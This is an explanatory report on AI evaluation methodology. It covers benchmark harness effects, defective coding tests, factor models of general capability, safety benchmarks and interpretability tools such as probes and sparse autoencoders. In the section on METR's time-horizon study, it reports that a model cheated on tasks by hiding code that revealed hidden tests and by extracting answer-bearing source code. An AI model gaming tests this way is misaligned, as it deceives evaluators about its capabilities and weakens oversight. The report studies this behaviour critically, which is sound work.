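Scores differed between the two harnesses by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so no fixed correction would convert one column into the other. Conclusions about effort also depend on the harness. Going from no reasoning to the maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the other, where scores were already close to the ceiling.

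OpenAI had examined the cause two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its report, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with its finding.

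ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its developer's own tools. OpenAI recommends comparing models with settings that match real use. Customers choosing a product would probably agree, since they buy the model and its memory features together. But if each company supplies its own harness, a difference in scores may come from the software rather than the model. The shared harness removes the difference in software, but it penalises a model more if its training has led it to rely on retained reasoning.

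Comparing scores from different test harnesses mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the harness, so it measures neither one alone. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this problem in many reports, including TNW's own, which compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points. With both models in the Standard harness, the gain is about 55 points, which is still very large.

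### What to do with runs that cheat

A model can also pass a test in a way that the test's designers did not intend. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon does not measure how long the model itself keeps running.

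METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. It calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

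| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose that in ten runs on long tasks, a model succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 40% if they are discarded. Its success rate without cheating would have been somewhere between 20% and 70%, because nobody knows what it would have done in the other five runs. Discarding those runs gives the right answer only if the model would have done as well in them as in the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If some cheating went undetected, even 20% may be too high.

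METR considered none of its three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate has a very wide interval. The 11.3-hour figure depends on how METR detects and treats cheating. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so a change in the instructions could change the measured horizon even if the model's abilities stay the same.

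On ImageNet, the ranking of models was more stable than their scores, but here the scoring rule changes the ranking too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a score of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and behind another, Claude Mythos. A score of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This seems reasonable, although OpenAI supplied those benchmark results.

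### Tests that reject correct answers

The grader may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. A model reads the report and changes the code, and its answer counts as correct only if the code then passes a set of hidden tests. To select the problems, OpenAI had three engineers check each candidate in 2024.

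By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

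The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a model had failed them, and a defective test makes failure more likely. The audit found about 82 defective problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Tests that reject correct solutions are probably much rarer among the other 362 problems, since o3 regularly passed them. But the audit could not show how many of those 362 have tests that accept incorrect solutions, because that fault helps a model pass.

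If all 82 problems (16.4% of the benchmark) were impossible to solve from their descriptions, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. Further gains could then come from models having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

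It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which began with an automated check of all 731 public problems, whether or not models had solved them. The check flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these defective, and human engineers judged 249 defective, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is defective. Unlike the earlier figure, this one applies to the whole benchmark, and it counts problems whose tests are so weak that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group reviewed the 445 unflagged problems, so the estimate omits any defects there.

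## From benchmark scores to a latent ability

OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tests. It is harder to check whether a high score on a sound benchmark reflects a broader ability, such as reasoning. A benchmark's builders can argue that its problems represent the ability well, and researchers can compare scores on many benchmarks to look for a common cause.

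### How benchmark authors support their claims

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how developers of language-model benchmarks justify what they claim to measure. They began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" cut these to 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini to pick out the articles that tested the abilities of language models with a benchmark of text or images, which left 522. A team of 29 experts read those, dropped any that only repackaged older benchmarks or failed the other criteria, and kept 445.

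| What the article did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence, since it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

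On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a two-point gap between two models in a ranking could easily be due to chance.

### One ability behind several scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that many flawed benchmarks together can still give a good estimate of an ability, because the flaws peculiar to each one tend to average out. (A flaw that they all share, such as a format that some models handle badly, does not average out.) Psychologists make the same argument about questionnaires, and their standard tool is the *factor model*. With a single ability it is

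$x_{ij} = \lambda_i f_j + e_{ij}$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model *j* on test *i*, rescaled so that each test has mean 0 and variance 1 across the models. The ability of model *j* is $f_j$, also scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly test *i* is linked to the ability. The error $e_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the score, including chance, odd wording and any skill that only this test requires. The errors are independent of the ability and of each other.

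Take three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Since the errors are independent, two tests correlate only through the ability, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

- Tests 1 and 2: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Tests 1 and 3: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- Tests 2 and 3: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

A researcher who has only the correlations can recover the loadings. For test 1, the loading is √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9. But three correlations always suffice to calculate three loadings, so a good fit to three tests is no evidence for the model. With a fourth test, the model can fail. If the fourth loading is 0.6, its correlations with the other tests are 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the model requires the product of the two pairs' correlations to be the same for every split. Here 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.3024.

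A factor model treats scores as rising in a straight line with ability, which cannot be right near 0% or 100%. *Item-response models* use an S-shaped curve instead. In the version that Kearns adapts, the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

$P_{ij} = c_i + \dfrac{1 - c_i}{1 + \exp[-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)]}$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is its *discrimination* (how sharply the probability rises around that difficulty) and $c_i$ is the chance of guessing correctly. For a question with five options, $c_i$ is 0.2. If $a_i$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Two units more ability raises this to about 90%, and two units less lowers it to about 30%.

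*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models, describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive. The equations require only a table of scores and would work equally well on a table of house prices.

### Other causes of the same correlations

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had collected for 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, which the paper treats as strong evidence for a "general capability" factor. Psychologists have argued over this inference since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively and proposed general intelligence as the reason. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) extends the dispute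 to language models, separating the correlations, which hardly anyone denies, from the claim that a single capacity causes them.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that *overlapping skills* can produce the regularity without any general ability. Suppose that there are 10,000 small, independent skills, and that each test score is the sum of the skills the test happens to need. Test 1 needs 8,100 of them, test 2 needs 6,400 and test 3 needs 4,900, all drawn at random. Tests 1 and 2 will then share about 81% × 64% of the skills, or 5,184. If all the skills vary equally between models, the correlation is the number of shared skills divided by the geometric mean of the two totals:

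$5184 / \sqrt{8100 \times 6400} = 0.72$

The other two correlations come to 0.63 and 0.56, exactly as before. With a fourth test that needs 3,600 skills, the correlations would also satisfy the check on opposite pairs. No analysis of the correlations can distinguish this case from the one-factor model, even though any skill that affects every test here does so only by chance.

Abilities may also *strengthen each other* as they develop, an account known as mutualism. Suppose that *x* and *y* depend on unrelated starting talents *u* and *v*, and that each also gains half a unit for every unit of the other:

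$x = u + 0.5y, \quad y = v + 0.5x$

Solving the equations gives *x* = (*u* + 0.5*v*)/0.75 and *y* = (*v* + 0.5*u*)/0.75. If *u* and *v* vary equally, *x* and *y* correlate at 0.8. In a language model, practice with code might help with mathematics, and vice versa.

*Shared training data* can make a language model's scores correlate, a possibility that hardly arises with people. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. A model trained on more of the web has seen more chemistry and more code, so it will tend to score higher on both, even if learning chemistry doesn't help it with code. The one-factor equation fits this case too, but $f_j$ then stands for the amount of training data, which is a common cause of the scores but not an ability of the model.

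Training experiments could separate these accounts, because they predict different effects of an intervention.

| Source of the correlations | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| One common ability | Anything that raises the ability raises the three standardised scores in the ratio 9 : 8 : 7 |
| Overlapping skills | Training a skill that only tests 1 and 2 need raises both and leaves test 3 alone |
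| Mutual strengthening | Training one ability speeds up later learning of the others, and the correlations grow during training |
| Shared data | Removing the text relevant to one test lowers that score and leaves the others alone |

A leaderboard cannot provide such evidence, because finished models differ in data, size and design at once. Researchers would have to train many models that differ only in their data, which is affordable for small models. Kearns suggests altering the internal circuits associated with an ability and measuring which scores change. The answer may well be a mixture, which may differ between small and large models.

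### Model size and release date

Researchers have so far mostly worked with existing scores and tried to remove the obvious common causes of correlation statistically. Kearns took the accuracy of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of the hardest BIG-Bench tasks, which range from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when he subtracted from each score what the model's size would predict, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

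An ordinary factor model with five factors produced one that dominated, with 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concluded that it was a proxy for size and built a *structured capabilities model*, in which each ability depends partly on size:

$f_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + \epsilon_{kj}$

Here $f_{kj}$ is the level of ability *k* in model *j*, $n_j$ is the number of weights, $w_k$ is the effect of size on that ability and $\epsilon_{kj}$ is the part that size does not explain. He also rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped curve. He then found three large factors instead of one dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They correspond loosely to simple counting and parsing, to common sense and short reasoning, and to keeping track of many steps.

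This does not establish that the general factor was an illusion caused by size. A version with rescaled scores but no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Also, larger models may score better on everything because size gives them more of a real general ability. Subtracting the effect of size would then remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

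Kearns also tested how well his method predicts scores. He left out one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models to fit the relationship between those abilities and scores on the missing task. He then predicted the remaining models' scores on that task. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method based on *principal components*, which does not account for error specific to one test, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. It beat the earlier method on 12 of 19 tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Kearns makes no causal claim, because the data are observational. The 4,395 models are also probably not independent, since public leaderboards contain many variants of the same base model. An earlier study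 of the same leaderboard removed redundant models and kept only 591 of 3,862.

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their size, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date instead. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, which had published them by July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with results on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meant to represent paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Zhu extracted three factors. The largest, the general factor, accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on it. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so these data cannot show how much of the general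 factor is a trend over time. Release date also reflects better data and training methods, so adjusting for it carries the same risk as adjusting for size.

The number of abilities is just as uncertain. Zhu found one factor using *parallel analysis*, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random numbers. Kearns found five with the same method, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight with a looser rule. Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare, because a factor's share of the shared variance depends on how many factors the researcher extracts, and is 100% by construction when there is only one.

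The economic benchmarks did not form a separate ability under Zhu's rule, but three factors explained 81% of the variation in a held-out economic score, compared with 77% for a plain average of the other eleven benchmarks. This gain was small but statistically clear, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted worse overall. The extra factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so a single number seems to lose some information about every kind of test, not only economic ones.

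Krakauer reports that the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, the first principal component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. He suggests that newer reasoning models are more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. Saturation could also lower the share of variance explained, because once every model scores above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are largely noise, which does not correlate across tests.

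### An ability or an index

Ranking models requires a single number, whether or not a single ability exists. In a factor model, the ability causes the scores, and psychologists call such a measure *reflective*. In a *composite*, such as socio-economic status, the scores instead make up the index. Replacing the tests in a reflective measure with equally good ones should therefore leave its meaning the same, whereas changing the parts of a composite changes what it is.

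The Epoch Capabilities Index has features of both. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes it as a composite of 41 benchmarks on a "general capability" scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used an item-response model for whole benchmarks:

$\text{score}(m, b) = \dfrac{1}{1 + \exp[-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)]}$

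$C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The equation lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0 and benchmark B a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. A model that scores 73% on A has a capability of 1, while a model that scores only 50% on B has a capability of 2. The difficulties come from models tested on both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

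Under a causal reading, this equation is a reflective model, because capability determines every score. One extra unit of capability should therefore raise the log-odds of success on each benchmark by that benchmark's slope. Real AI models depart from this systematically. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* takes its title from what remains after removing the main dimension. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they assumed one for simplicity.

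Epoch AI justifies combining benchmarks into one number by showing that their scores are correlated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, and it was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for those in different categories (0.68). If mathematics tests measured a separate mathematical ability, the difference should be larger. Epoch AI warns, however, that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so these correlations may be too high. The index also predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85 (where 1 is a perfect fit), compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks, but this fit may also be inflated because the index and the time horizons have both risen steadily over time.

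It is safer to treat the Epoch Capabilities Index as a composite with good predictive value. Epoch AI's decisions fit this reading. It planned to let users who disagreed with its selection of benchmarks choose their own, and it publishes separate versions for mathematics and software. A composite is enough for following the general pace of progress. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers test, used the index this way, and two of its main results kept the same direction when it substituted Artificial Analysis's index. But a developer who trains a model only on programming will raise the model's index without necessarily improving anything else. Readers can use Epoch AI's curves to convert a particular score into an expected result on each benchmark.

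### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

If general capability raises scores on nearly every test, it may also raise scores on tests meant to measure something else. Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) examined this in benchmarks that developers use to show that models are getting safer. It condensed each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into a capability score and correlated that score with the safety results. The correlation was high for around half of the safety benchmarks.

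Measures of alignment, truthfulness and resistance to fixed sets of misleading inputs correlated strongly with capability. Bias, *calibration* (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had fairly low correlations. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and for the risk of helping to make weapons, the correlations were negative. The title refers to the danger that a company could present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

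A strong correlation does not make a safety benchmark invalid. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements by mistake, and that is a real improvement for users. The mistake would be to credit the rise to a safety technique, or to assume that the model has also become more honest about what it knows. Suppose that two honesty tests correlate 0.9 and 0.8 with capability. Capability alone would make them correlate at 0.72 with each other. If their actual correlation is 0.85, the correlation that remains among equally capable models is

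$\dfrac{0.85 - 0.72}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.9^2)(1 - 0.8^2)}} \approx 0.50$

which suggests that the tests share something besides capability. It could be honesty, or only a similar style of question. A low correlation with capability is no guarantee either, since a test marked at random would have one too.

*Safetywashing* also concludes that theoretical work on alignment is a counterproductive guide for safety research. Correlations between benchmarks cannot support a claim that broad, because they show what existing tests measure, not which ideas would lead to better tests.

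The correlations date from mid-2024 and describe models that are now old. Later training methods may have strengthened some of them and eliminated others. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) still call the relationship between capability and robust safety "under-characterized". One obstacle they identify is that laboratories test safety with different attacks, numbers of attempts and judges, so the results are hard to compare across models. They recommend reporting capability and safety separately instead of merging them into one score.

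## Information found inside a network and information the network uses

Two models can get the same score on an honesty test for different reasons, and further tests may not reveal the difference. Some researchers therefore look at a network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They can often read a property such as grammar or sentiment from these numbers, but the network may produce its output without using that property.

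### What a probe measures

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property out of a network's activations. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher takes five steps:

1. Run sentences through a network whose weights stay fixed.
2. Record the activations for each word at one layer.
3. Label each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
4. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations.
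5. Test it on new sentences.

High accuracy shows that the property can be read from that layer. A small invented network shows why this is not enough to conclude that the network uses it. The network judges whether a review is positive (*s* = 1) or negative (*s* = −1). Reviews are also formal (*f* = 1) or informal (*f* = −1). One layer has two units,

$a_1 = s + f, \quad a_2 = s - f$

and the output is $a_1 + a_2 = 2s$. A probe that computes $a_1 - a_2 = 2f$ reads formality perfectly. Now replace both units by their average, which is *s*. The probe gets 0 for every review, so formality is no longer readable, but the output is still 2*s*. Both units carried formality, and removing it changed nothing.

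*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work on real networks in which a probe was highly accurate, but pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

### Control tasks

A probe may also do well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a *control task*. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

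They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

ELMo could not have used the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after it was trained. The largest probe still predicted them from ELMo's representations with 92.8% accuracy.

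Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may therefore have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Other researchers dispute how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task looks nothing like language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best model for the control task just memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based method reached 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective method in the comparison, although other evidence in the same study had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that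 success on random tags can come only from the probe, since the network's activations may also help.

A control can test for a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a model's internal state into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the model's written reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To rule this out, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.

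*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the network's representation encodes the property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means only that the information is present. The formality probe would have high selectivity, because two units hold too little information for it to memorise a vocabulary in the control task, but the network does not use formality.

### Explanation maps that ignore the network

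A *saliency map* is meant to mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for the chosen class would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map that outlines a bird looks convincing when the network classifies the image as a bird.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look very different from the trained network's. In the other test, they trained networks on random labels. Some methods failed because their maps depended on neither the weights nor the labels. Adebayo and colleagues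 compare these methods to edge detectors, which trace the outlines in an image without any training.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), plain gradient maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized, but maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values kept the outline of a bird throughout. The multiplication preserves the outline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels are 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradient is pure noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many methods gave sensible-looking maps for a digit classifier that did no better than guessing, and that only two of the methods tested fully passed both checks.

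The result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. For some methods, maps that looked much the same differed on numerical measures. The visual comparison matters more if the map is meant for people to view.

Developers can run the test on their own methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did so and reported that its maps changed considerably as the weights became random. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map that changes with the weights may still mark the wrong pixels.

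### The dispute over attention weights

Many language networks use *attention*, which combines information from several words in a weighted average. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they can look like measures of each word's importance.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on a range of language tasks. The attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. Jain and Wallace also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. This can happen because different weights can produce the same average. If three words contribute the values 2, 1 and 0, putting all the weight on the second word gives an average of 1, and so does splitting the weight equally between the first and third.

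Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. In the example, only the weights change while the values stay fixed, but a network trained with different weights would probably have learned different values. They proposed four tests:

- compare the model with one that weights all words equally;
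- measure how much the weights vary between random seeds;
- freeze the weights from a trained model and see how useful they are in a diagnostic model;
- train a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention.

They could still find alternative weights, but these did poorly in the diagnostic model. They concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation.

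The two findings are compatible. Different weights can produce the same prediction, so a plausible-looking set of weights is weak evidence about why the model answered as it did. The original weights may still have affected the answer. A network with weights of 0, 1 and 0 takes its value from the second word's position, although that value may include information from neighbouring words because earlier parts of the network have already mixed it in.

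*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises great caution but notes a practical use for attention weights: they can reveal when a model is focusing on parts of the data known to be irrelevant. Copying attention patterns from one checkpoint into another, as Baherwani and colleagues did, gives stronger evidence than the weights alone.

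### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

A probe can find only properties that a researcher has thought to label. *Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are meant to find a network's own features without labels. They are based on the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space, with only a few active at a time.

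An SAE is a second network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a long list of numbers $z_j$, most of them zero, which researchers call *latents*. The decoder has one direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ for each latent and adds up the active ones to approximate the original vector:

$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by proxies:

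- *Reconstruction error* is the average squared distance between **x** and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Researchers often convert it to *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.
- *Sparsity* is usually the number of latents active at once, with fewer being better.
- The *automatic interpretability score* tests whether a latent has a simple description. One language model describes the latent from texts that strongly activate it. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. If half of those texts do, guessing scores 0.5.

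An SAE can do well on all three without finding the true features. Suppose a network has two features, along the two axes of a plane, and produces the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) equally often. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs every activation and uses 4/3 latents on average. Adding a third latent for the diagonal makes the SAE sparser, because it can then reconstruct each activation with a single latent, but the third latent represents a combination of two features. A language model could probably describe that latent accurately too.

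### Tests with random networks and random features

If interpretability scores measure learned features, they should be much lower for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, interpretability scores and reconstruction errors were similar for the trained and random networks.

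The interpretability scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh random noise. The scores therefore depend on regularities in the text, some of which survive even in a random network. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A latent can be accurately described as responding to the word *Tuesday* even if the network has learned nothing about days.

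The scores do sometimes separate trained networks from random ones. The gap was larger for small models, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the scores clearly distinguished trained from random one-layer networks. In another study they cite, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also note that an SAE may faithfully describe what a random network does, including how it passes on the structure of its inputs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high interpretability scores for a random version of GPT-2, but the SAE latents did not recur when the SAEs were retrained from new seeds. Checking whether latents recur may therefore be a useful addition to the scores.

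In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data, for which they knew the true features. They built each activation of 100 numbers from about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAEs had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, a similar design, closely matched only three of the 3,200 with an explained variance of about 0.67. The failures therefore depend on the SAE's design as well as on the use of explained variance as a proxy.

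They then trained SAEs on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, while fixing parts of them at random values. One baseline had random decoder directions, and another had a random encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

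- *Reconstruction:* explained variance was 0.85 for one fully trained design, 0.79 for its soft-frozen version and about 0.6 for the other two baselines.
- *Interpretability:* another design scored 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 when soft-frozen.
- *Reading a concept from the single best latent:* at one level of sparsity, the SAE with random directions equalled the fully trained one at 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50.
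- *Editing facts through the latents:* the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, the soft-frozen one up to 0.78, and the one with random directions 0.57 to 0.62.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, but the closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which can learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction starts nearly at right angles to almost any feature, so reaching a similarity of 0.6 is a large move towards that feature. The fully random directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, which suggests that those two scores reflect some learning. The test of single latents is the most doubtful, since an SAE with 73,728 latents will contain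 some that match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself.

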